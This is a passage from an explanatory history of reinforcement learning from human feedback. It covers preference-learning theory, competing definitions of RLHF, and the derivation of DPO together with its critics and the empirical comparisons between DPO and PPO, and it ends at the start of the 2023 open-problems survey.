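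The call announced eight invited speakers, seven from universities, one from Meta and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. *Learning from Pairwise Preferences: From Search Rankings to ChatBots* (Joachims, 2023) connected chatbots with search. *Dueling Bandits for Online Preference Learning* (Yue, 2023) dealt with finding the best option by repeatedly trying two and learning only which one won. *Eliciting Human Judgments for Moral Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2023) was about moral judgements. Dorsa Sadigh's talk, *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences*, was about choosing the most informative questions, so that a robot needs to ask a person fewer of them. Sadigh also proposed using language models, which OpenAI was itself training, to help train robots when preferences are hard to specify.

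Saha, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues published a programme under the workshop's title, listing about 40 short papers that were not part of the conference's formal proceedings. One presented direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The tutorial in New Orleans

On 11 December 2023 Saha taught a tutorial at NeurIPS with Aditya Gopalan of the Indian Institute of Science, who had co-supervised Saha's doctorate. In *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2023) planned 90 minutes of lecture, half an hour of demonstrations and a half-hour panel on aligning AI with people. Their three opening examples were voting, recommender systems and, last, ChatGPT.

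Most of the lecture was about how many judgements are needed and in what form, a question the InstructGPT paper had settled by practice. The running example was a person choosing among films. If the person never errs, 19 pairwise comparisons are enough to find the favourite of 20 films, because each eliminates one film. If the person instead picks the best of five at a time, each question eliminates four films, so five questions are enough.

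Real people, in Saha and Gopalan's description, are "noisy, dynamic, impatient". To allow for noise they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to larger sets. If each item i has a score θᵢ, the chance that a person picks it from a set S is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{\theta_j}}$$

For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Saha and Gopalan then presented a limit on any method of finding a nearly best item among n. Let ε be the shortfall from the best item that one will accept, δ the accepted chance of failure, and m the number of places the person ranks, so that m = 1 means naming only the winner. In the hardest cases the number of questions is at least some constant times

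$$\frac{n}{m\,\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Halving ε quadruples the number. The formula does not include the size of the set shown to the person, so showing five films at once no longer has the large advantage it had when the person never erred. A larger set covers more items, but the best one stands out less. Suppose one item scores 0.2 more than its rivals, which all score the same. Against one rival, it wins 55% to 45%. Against four, it wins 23% of the time and each rival wins 19%, a difference that is much harder to detect.

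OpenAI had asked its annotators to rank between four and nine outputs. By this result, picking only the best of nine would have been hardly more informative than picking the better of two, and the value lay in having people rank the rest. The theorem measures the number of questions, though, not the time they take, and a person takes longer to rank nine outputs than to compare two. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. Saha and Gopalan called this technique rank breaking and cited a 2014 paper on partial rankings.

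A language model does not choose from a fixed list, and nobody can estimate a separate score for every possible answer. For large sets of options, Saha and Gopalan replaced the list of scores with a function g that can score any option:

$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \text{link}\big(g(x) - g(y)\big)$$

If the link is the logistic function, this is the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model, with g in place of r. The sources they cited for this setting included a 2009 paper by Yue and Joachims, both speakers in Hawaii, on improving search engines. Saha and Gopalan also covered preferences that change over time and preferences that depend on the user, which InstructGPT's reward function does not include.

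They reached RLHF late in the lecture, under the heading "PbRL as RLHF" (PbRL is preference-based reinforcement learning). They listed six works from 2014 to 2023 under the words "Very few works!", called their own field's theoretical developments unsatisfactory, and described the area as predominantly applied, naming DeepMind and OpenAI. The open problems they listed at the end included the alignment of language models, whether the logistic function is good enough for modelling preferences, and how much is lost by learning from preferences instead of rewards, which they said nobody had measured. For further reading on RLHF, they referred students to the Hugging Face post, OpenAI and the InstructGPT paper, much as the spring's lecturers had done.

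### A wider definition

That same month Timo Kaufmann, Paul Weng, Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier released the first version of their survey of RLHF. Bengs had co-organised the workshop, and Hüllermeier had co-edited *Preference Learning*, the book at the top of Saha and Gopalan's reading list. Kaufmann and colleagues called their survey the "canonical continuation" of Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning.

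They defined RLHF as the broader category of approaches in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. Preference-based reinforcement learning falls inside it, as the part that uses relative judgements. So does semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a term from 2016 for learning from feedback on only some of an agent's experiences. The survey sorts ten types of feedback by which of these terms covers them. All ten count as RLHF:

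| Type of feedback | What the person does | Narrower term that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary trajectory comparisons | Picks the better of two recorded behaviours | Preference-based |
| Trajectory rankings | Orders several recorded behaviours | Preference-based |
| State preferences | Says which situation is better | Preference-based |
| Action preferences | Says which move is better in a situation | Preference-based |
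| Binary critique | Marks a behaviour good or bad | Semi-supervised |
| Scalar feedback | Gives a score | Semi-supervised |
| Corrections | Improves on what the agent did | None |
| Action advice | Recommends a move | None |
| Implicit feedback | Reacts or acts without meaning to teach | None |
| Natural language | Comments in words | None |

A trajectory is the sequence of situations an agent encounters and actions it takes. If a chatbot's answer counts as a trajectory, InstructGPT's training data falls into a single category, rankings.

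Kaufmann and colleagues classify the types of feedback covered by their wider definition using six attributes, including how many behaviours the person judges at once, whether the person only watches or also takes part, and whether the person means to teach. In one type, reward sketching, people watch a recording and use the mouse to draw a curve of how well the agent is doing at each moment. Such methods make comparisons look less inevitable. Each comparison carries little information, and the survey cites evidence that reward models trained on comparisons can reward features that merely happen to accompany good behaviour.

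The survey does not cover everything that its definition admits. Kaufmann and colleagues set four criteria for the work they would concentrate on:

1. Reward modelling. The system learns a reward model, though they acknowledged that one can also do RLHF without one.
2. Human-defined objective. Feedback is the only source of truth about the goal. This excludes systems in which people merely supplement a reward that an engineer has written.
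3. Interactive and online learning. People give feedback while the system learns. This excludes imitation of demonstrations, which was the first stage of InstructGPT.
4. Scalable and asynchronous feedback. The agent does not have to wait for a person, and nobody has to be present all the time.

Applied strictly, the third criterion would exclude much of the university work on language models at the time. Anthropic's weekly rounds of new comparisons meet it, but training on a downloaded copy of those comparisons does not. Kaufmann and colleagues mention this offline work but say they do not cover it in detail.

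### Why language models were not at the centre

In the April 2024 revision, Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that language models were "not the primary focus" and called them one specific application area. They said they would concentrate on control tasks, such as moving a robot. Treating the two separately makes technical sense because the learner gets different information from a comparison in each case.

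In control, an agent passes through a series of states s and takes an action a in each. The reward model R scores single steps, while the annotator judges a whole clip. The Bradley–Terry model therefore applies to sums over the steps h of clips 1 and 2:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_h \gamma^h R(s_h^{1},a_h^{1}) - \sum_h \gamma^h R(s_h^{2},a_h^{2})\Big)$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the clips, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later steps count for less. If γ = 1, and one clip has three steps worth 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 while another has steps worth 0.5, 0 and 0, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so an annotator should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. The annotator never says which step led to the preference. Training the reward model on many clips provides an estimate for each step, because steps that keep appearing in preferred clips acquire high rewards. The agent then gets guidance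 at every step.

The same terms can describe a chatbot. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes once, at the end. But this environment is deterministic, since adding a given token to a text always has the same result. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore offer a simpler description, in which the prompt is the context, a whole answer is one action, and an annotator's comparison is a duel between two actions. This is a contextual dueling bandit problem, the subject of much of Saha and Gopalan's tutorial. The learner no longer has to explore how its environment behaves, which allows simpler training methods, including DPO.

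However, this removes the guidance for individual steps. Kaufmann and colleagues cite later work that partly restores it by dividing an answer's score among its tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which show how heavily the model draws on each token.

The famous case of RLHF is therefore formally an unusually simple one, which is a good argument for a definition that extends beyond language models. It also means that much of a survey focused on control covers difficulties that chatbot builders do not have.

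### Two definitions from the same year

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), had given a narrower definition in July. They used the name for methods that combine collecting feedback, modelling a reward and optimising a policy. They wrote mainly about language models, but their definition allows any form of feedback, so a robot trained from comparisons or from scores counts under both definitions. Both groups also treat demonstrations as separate from the method itself.

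Casper and colleagues define RLHF as including a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues use the reward model only as a criterion for choosing papers, and still count a system that learns a policy directly from people's judgements as RLHF. The choice of definition affects which problems count as fundamental, because Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. A flaw that can be fixed only by dropping the reward model is therefore fundamental under their definition, but not under the wider one, which can still count the fixed system as RLHF.

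The wider definition covers a longer history and more kinds of evidence about what people want, but it explains less about InstructGPT, which made the name famous. InstructGPT depended on a pretrained model, written demonstrations and OpenAI's own guidelines for annotators, none of which follows from the idea that human feedback defines an objective. Casper and colleagues do include pretraining, as an optional step before the three main ones.

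The two groups also gave RLHF different origins. Casper and colleagues traced it to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers people's goals from their behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues mentioned early systems that learned from human rewards and advice, but traced the modern method to the preference-based reinforcement learning of 2011.

### Old foundations or a famous name

Preference-learning researchers may have been recovering the method's real foundations, or trying to attach older work to a newly famous name.

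The best evidence that RLHF has its foundations in preference learning is in the laboratories' own writing. Kaufmann and colleagues point out in their survey that Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper almost everyone cites as the start of modern RLHF, used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" themselves. The survey's examples of early use of the name "RLHF" come from Anthropic and OpenAI papers and announcements in 2021 and 2022. On this evidence, preference-learning researchers had good reason to treat RLHF as part of their field, since the laboratories had started within it and later renamed the work.

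The mathematics of preference learning also matches that of RLHF, at least for the reward model. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) treats reward modelling in RLHF as "exactly the problem of preference learning", so it can apply results from one to the other. This equivalence covers only one of InstructGPT's three stages, and the paper leaves the other two, the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning, unchanged.

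The idea of doing without a reward model was old. The 2011 papers used comparisons to learn a policy directly, and learning a reward first was a later extension. Most of the methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed in 2017 had no reward model. So when DPO appeared at the workshop in 2023, this community already knew its general aim, although its method was new.

The same researchers also supply most of the evidence that the field had not laid the foundations in advance. Saha and Gopalan's slide described the work as scarce and the theory as weak. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the first guarantee that an agent would learn the best policy online from comparisons of trajectories came in 2020, three years after OpenAI and DeepMind had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. It relied on an algorithm adapted from dueling bandits. Nearly all the later guarantees assume that the true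 reward, or the true model of how people give feedback, is among the candidates the learner considers. They therefore leave open whether the Bradley–Terry model describes real annotators, the question most important to a critic of InstructGPT.

Researchers also followed popular usage in choosing "RLHF" as the umbrella term. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues centres on control and robotics, but its title uses the name that readers associated with ChatGPT. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge "overlapping and sometimes conflicting usage" in the literature. Some researchers confine preference-based reinforcement learning to methods without a reward model, while others, including Christiano and colleagues and Wirth and colleagues, include reward learning in it. Kaufmann and colleagues present their own distinctions as an interpretation of how most people now use the words. If the two terms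 began as synonyms, nothing in the research required the newer one to become the general name. Researchers could have widened the older term to include corrections and comments, and kept "RLHF" for language models.

Preference-learning research did lay the foundations for how a machine learns from comparisons. The case for calling it the foundation of RLHF as a whole is much weaker, because it did not supply the pretrained models, customers' prompts or organised annotation that made the method work at OpenAI's scale. The renaming was still useful, because a researcher who searched for RLHF could now find twenty years of results on rankings, or learn that a robot's user can give feedback in ways other than choosing between two clips.

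The wider meaning also did not win general acceptance. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it in a framework for the many ways people communicate preferences, intentions and knowledge to an agent. But *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an academic text with no particular focus on chatbots, still defines RLHF as a paradigm for fine-tuning large language models. It also counts training on a fixed set of comparisons as one of two forms of RLHF, although Kaufmann and colleagues had treated such work as peripheral in their survey.

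Two journals published surveys of RLHF in the summer of 2025. The one by Kaufmann and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* on 27 July, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2025), whose subtitle limits the subject to language models, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* on 10 September. By then Kaufmann and colleagues had moved somewhat towards the common usage. Their new abstract still gives control and robotics the fullest coverage, but it also mentions a dedicated section on language models.

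## Training without a reward model: direct preference optimization and its critics

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to replace the last two stages of OpenAI's recipe with one. Their method, DPO, trains a language model on comparisons much as one trains a classifier. It has no separate reward model, and the language model generates no text during training. Ouyang and colleagues had left simpler ways of using the comparisons to future research. DPO was one, and in theory it optimized the same objective as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

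Earlier researchers had also sought to do without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues contributed a derivation that starts from the laboratories' objective and ends in a loss simple enough for a small research group to use.

### From the objective to the loss

The derivation takes InstructGPT's objective without its last term: the average reward r, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any given reward, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

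$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the reference model. The formula multiplies its probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. No policy can do better than π_r, because for any policy π the objective at prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches when π and π_r are the same.

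Suppose the reference model gives two outputs a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. With β = 1 the best policy gives them 73% and 27%. With β = 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and with β = 0.1 the better output gets more than 99.9%.

Earlier researchers had derived the same formula, but it was hard to use with language models because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

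$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two outputs' rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

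Only probabilities that a language model can compute remain. The last step is the one OpenAI used for its reward model, making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, except that training now adjusts the policy π_θ itself:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w-u_l)\big)\big]$$

Here u_w is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and u_l is the same quantity for the other output.

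At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If an update raises the log-probability of the preferred output by 1 and lowers that of the other by 1, the preferred output becomes about 2.7 times as probable as before, and the other about 0.37 times as probable. The two logarithms now differ by 2. With β = 0.1, for example, this difference is scaled to 0.2, and since σ(0.2) = 0.55, the loss falls to 0.598. The difference between the logarithms would have to reach 10 for the policy to predict a 73% preference.

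Each comparison affects the next update in proportion to the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong choice. In this example, that probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 after the update. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that the change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same comparisons and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every such family of rewards includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref). The subtitle refers to the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, which acts as the score.

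### The Stanford experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, a version of GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier replaced the annotators, so the researchers could measure the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. Since the two methods have the same objective, the gap shows that DPO optimized it better.

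The DPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time.

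People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when the prompt left that out. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it matched people's choices better. But the change in wording shifted GPT-4's preference by seven points, more than DPO's four-point lead over PPO when each was compared with human-written summaries. The direct human comparison is therefore better evidence.

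The third task, one-turn dialogue on Anthropic's data, lacked a useful PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find any prompt or setting that made it better than a base model. They instead compared DPO with a compute-heavy substitute that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat this substitute, which is a good result but doesn't show that DPO beats a well-trained PPO model in conversation.

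DPO's lower computing requirements mattered to universities as much as its scores did. DPO doesn't require repeatedly generating and scoring new answers during training, and Rafailov and colleagues had done little tuning of its settings. It still needs data comparing answers, which universities also found hard to get.

### What a limited set of comparisons can support

DPO's derivation gives the best policy for a known reward, but it doesn't show how accurately the reward can be estimated from a limited dataset. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied that problem four months before the DPO paper, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. Estimating those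 weights resembles training only the last layer of InstructGPT's reward model.

With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is at most about

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. But the formula weights errors by how well the comparisons cover them. An answer that rarely appears in the data can have a badly wrong score while the overall error looks small.

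A policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer will favor answers that the reward model overrates. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which this policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the annotators supply. So a reward model can pass a statistical test of accuracy and still produce a bad policy.

Their remedy, pessimism, is to judge a policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. Suppose one answer has an estimated score of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and a rarely seen answer has 1.5, give or take 1.0. The ordinary policy picks the second, but the pessimistic policy picks the first because its lowest plausible score is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the second. In the four-answer case, pessimism makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, when the data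 cover the best policy's answers reasonably well, no method can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor.

This gave a theoretical reason for InstructGPT's KL penalty, which is a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the model near the reference model, and so near the answers that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues also examined OpenAI's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs. With enough data, this splitting leads to the right scores, but fitting the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model uses the same judgements more efficiently.

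Their main assumption does not hold for a large neural network that learns its own features, and they acknowledged that their algorithm may not be directly usable with one. The result is a warning about where reward models fail and offers no guarantee for any real system.

### When preferences look certain

In October 2023 Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the KL penalty can become entirely ineffective in DPO. They identified two approximations in RLHF, which replaces comparisons with scores and relies on the reward model for outputs unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first.

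"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" showed that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both in effect maximise the average log-odds of winning, log(q/(1 − q)), minus the KL penalty, where q is the chance that people prefer the policy's output to another one. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points can count more than five times as much as a gain of ten.

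If people always prefer one output to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between the two scores, which no finite penalty can offset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave an example in which the reference model assigns two outputs a probability of 50% each and people always prefer the first. DPO ends up assigning 100% to the first and 0% to the second, however strong the penalty is.

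People seldom agree unanimously on which answer is better, but small datasets make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With a single annotator per pair, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, the observed preference is always 100%. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap widens between the two answers' log-ratios (the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's). With β = 0.1, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.598, a gap of 20 gives 0.127, and a gap of 100 gives 0.00005. A larger β makes the loss flatten out sooner but doesn't give it a minimum at any finite gap.

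In theory, a reward model trained on the same data would also need infinite scores. In practice, developers regularise the model, so it underfits. This keeps the scores finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this safeguard, though developers can restore some of it by stopping training early.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed maximising the chance of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss

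$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in DPO. The loss reaches zero when the two logarithms differ by 1/(2τ), and it rises again if the policy goes further. In the example with two outputs, the winning output ends at 99% with τ = 0.1 and at 62% with τ = 1.

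The experiments that introduced IPO used only toy problems with three or four options and trained no language model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out a weakness that IPO shares with DPO. Both losses control the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, not how far each probability moves from the reference model. For example, when β is 0.1, DPO's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598 if the log-probability of the preferred output drops by 1 and that of the rejected output drops by 3. Both outputs have then become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to texts that nobody compared.

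### PPO against DPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this weakness. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has probability 0, so a policy that gives 10% to the first answer and 90% to the third minimises it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules out this policy, because the penalty for giving the third answer any probability is infinite.

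This exact case does not arise with language models, because they give every text a nonzero probability. In a less extreme simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer did not appear in the comparisons. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can produce minimises DPO's loss, as do some policies PPO cannot produce. DPO can therefore result in the same faulty policies as PPO does when it exploits flaws in the reward model, as well as other faulty policies that PPO would not produce.

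They then compared the methods on real tasks, including an iterative form of DPO in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the result:

| Task | Imitation only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
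| Competition-level problems in the same set | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, a harder programming set | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the two equal in 28%. On the safety data, the two forms of DPO were nearly as safe as PPO, or slightly safer, but less helpful.

DPO's safety result depended heavily on how the model and data were prepared. When both methods started from a model trained on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. First training the model to imitate safe answers from the preference data raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful. These results are consistent with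 the concern about coverage, since DPO did better when the model's own answers resembled those in the data.

PPO was just as sensitive to its settings. With batches of only 64 examples, the model trained with PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as before the training. Rescaling the reward raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model to 44.4%. Earlier studies in which PPO lost may therefore have tested a badly tuned version. But a researcher with one graphics processor might conclude from the same figures that DPO is the safer choice for anyone without the computing power to tune PPO.

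Xu and colleagues wrote that PPO performed best in all their experiments, but plain imitation did slightly better with the smallest programming model, of 7 billion parameters (30.0% against 29.4% on introductory problems). PPO's lead was largest in programming, where the reward came from running the code, as in RLVR, and not from human feedback. The dialogue result is the closest test of RLHF, but PPO's lead there was moderate, and another language model judged the responses.

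### Fresh answers and the later comparisons

Besides using a different algorithm, PPO differs from DPO in learning from answers the current model has just written. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already found that DPO also improves when trained on such answers. The paper's version with online exploration outperformed ordinary DPO on reward and in GPT-4's judgement.

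Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explained why DPO can need fewer comparisons when it trains on the current model's answers. In each round, the current model writes pairs of answers, an annotator compares them, and DPO updates the model. If each round includes enough comparisons, the update moves the model closer to the best policy, so its next answers are more informative to compare. Reducing the error to ε this way takes a number of comparisons proportional to C log(1/ε). In the worst case, any method that uses only the starting model's answers needs a number at least proportional to C/ε². C is larger when the starting model rarely produces the kinds of answers the best policy would give.

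For ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, C is multiplied by about 4.6 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Kim and colleagues also found in experiments that DPO on fresh answers outperformed DPO on a fixed set. Their proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that an annotator is available in every round. The result supports what Anthropic had reported from its weekly updates, and it suggests that much of PPO's advantage comes from fresh answers, not from reinforcement learning itself. People are too slow and expensive to judge every round, so developers usually have a language model or a reward model do it, which often brings back the component that DPO removed.

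The broadest recent test covers school mathematics. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs on versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with the same code and, as far as possible, the same data for every method. The online method that did best was a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to others the model wrote for the same prompt. The figures are the share of problems solved:

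| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO variant | 58.0% | not run |

SimPO, a relative of DPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. It went from last place to first as the model grew, so a ranking of methods at one size is a poor guide to their ranking at another. The clearest recent result in favour of online reinforcement learning is its 8.9-point lead over DPO at the smaller size, but the method was not run at 7 billion parameters, so whether the lead holds there is unknown.

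Li also compared 20 versions of DPO at the smaller size, with five runs each, and none beat the original by a statistically significant margin. Three years of new loss functions had made less difference than the choice between fresh and fixed data. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the gaps between the main methods shrank to about half a percentage point. These tests have one right answer per question, so they measure how well each method teaches a model to solve problems rather than how well it teaches a model to match people's preferences.

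Recent surveys broadly agree with these results. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes that PPO can outperform DPO when developers tune it carefully. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the comparisons cover few of the possible answers. It also reports that PPO beat DPO in dialogue by 42% to 30%, with 28% ties, but these figures are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, so they probably don't come from a separate test.

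### Who used DPO

In their comparison, Xu and colleagues wrote that PPO had produced the most successful applications at the time, ChatGPT and Claude, while strong results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. For the DPO results, they cited a 2023 release by the French company Mistral. OpenAI's announcement confirms that it used PPO for ChatGPT. For Claude and Mistral, the only source here is Xu and colleagues' outside account, which is too little evidence to show how common DPO became inside the laboratories.

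DPO's spread in research is easier to see. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is devoted to the method, and Kim and colleagues describe DPO and its variants as widely adopted. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners typically reserve DPO for models that already behave well and for clean data, because it performs poorly when labels are wrong.

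Cost remains a reason to choose DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that does research on the web. Training such an agent with online reinforcement learning means running long searches repeatedly. Its developers instead collected several attempts at each task, had a language model score them, and paired the best two with the worst two. They trained the agent with DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs, none of which needed a human judgement.

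### What DPO removed and what it kept

DPO showed that a developer can train a model people prefer without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which refuted one of the assumptions behind InstructGPT. Later evidence supports a weaker claim in the laboratories' favor, that reinforcement learning often gives better results for developers with the resources to run and tune it. Developers also still need some way to judge the model's new answers.

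DPO's loss uses the same Bradley–Terry model and comparison data as RLHF, so it also assumes that disagreement is noise and that one score can represent everyone's preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that, as long as the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are finite, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy even when people's preferences do not follow the model. If the model misdescribes the annotators, that policy is therefore wrong in the same way for both methods.

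## The 2023 survey of open problems and fundamental limitations

DPO kept the assumptions that disagreement is noise and that one score can serve everyone. Casper and colleagues questioned both, along with about twenty other features of RLHF, in a survey published in July 2023, two months after the DPO paper. Of its 32 authors, 29 listed a university affiliation, including eight at MIT, and none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They reviewed more than 250 papers, and the survey appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year. By October, Fred Sala was teaching its list of problems in Wisconsin.

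"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" objected that developers relied heavily on RLHF although nobody had systematically catalogued its known flaws. It did not argue for abandoning the method.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues described 23 problems and classified each as tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF.

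| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Training the policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the two together | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

The survey acknowledges in a footnote that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. An appendix gives a reason for every label, usually in a sentence or two, and describes five of the labels as marginal. Annotators' careless mistakes, for example, count as tractable because better working conditions and checks reduce them, although nobody can eliminate them. Reward models that generalise badly count as fundamental because no finite sample can represent every possible output, although better sampling reduces that problem too. The survey labels the first problem by whether developers can reduce it and the second by whether they can eliminate it, so the reasons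 are more useful than the ratio of 13 to 10.

### Problems with the feedback

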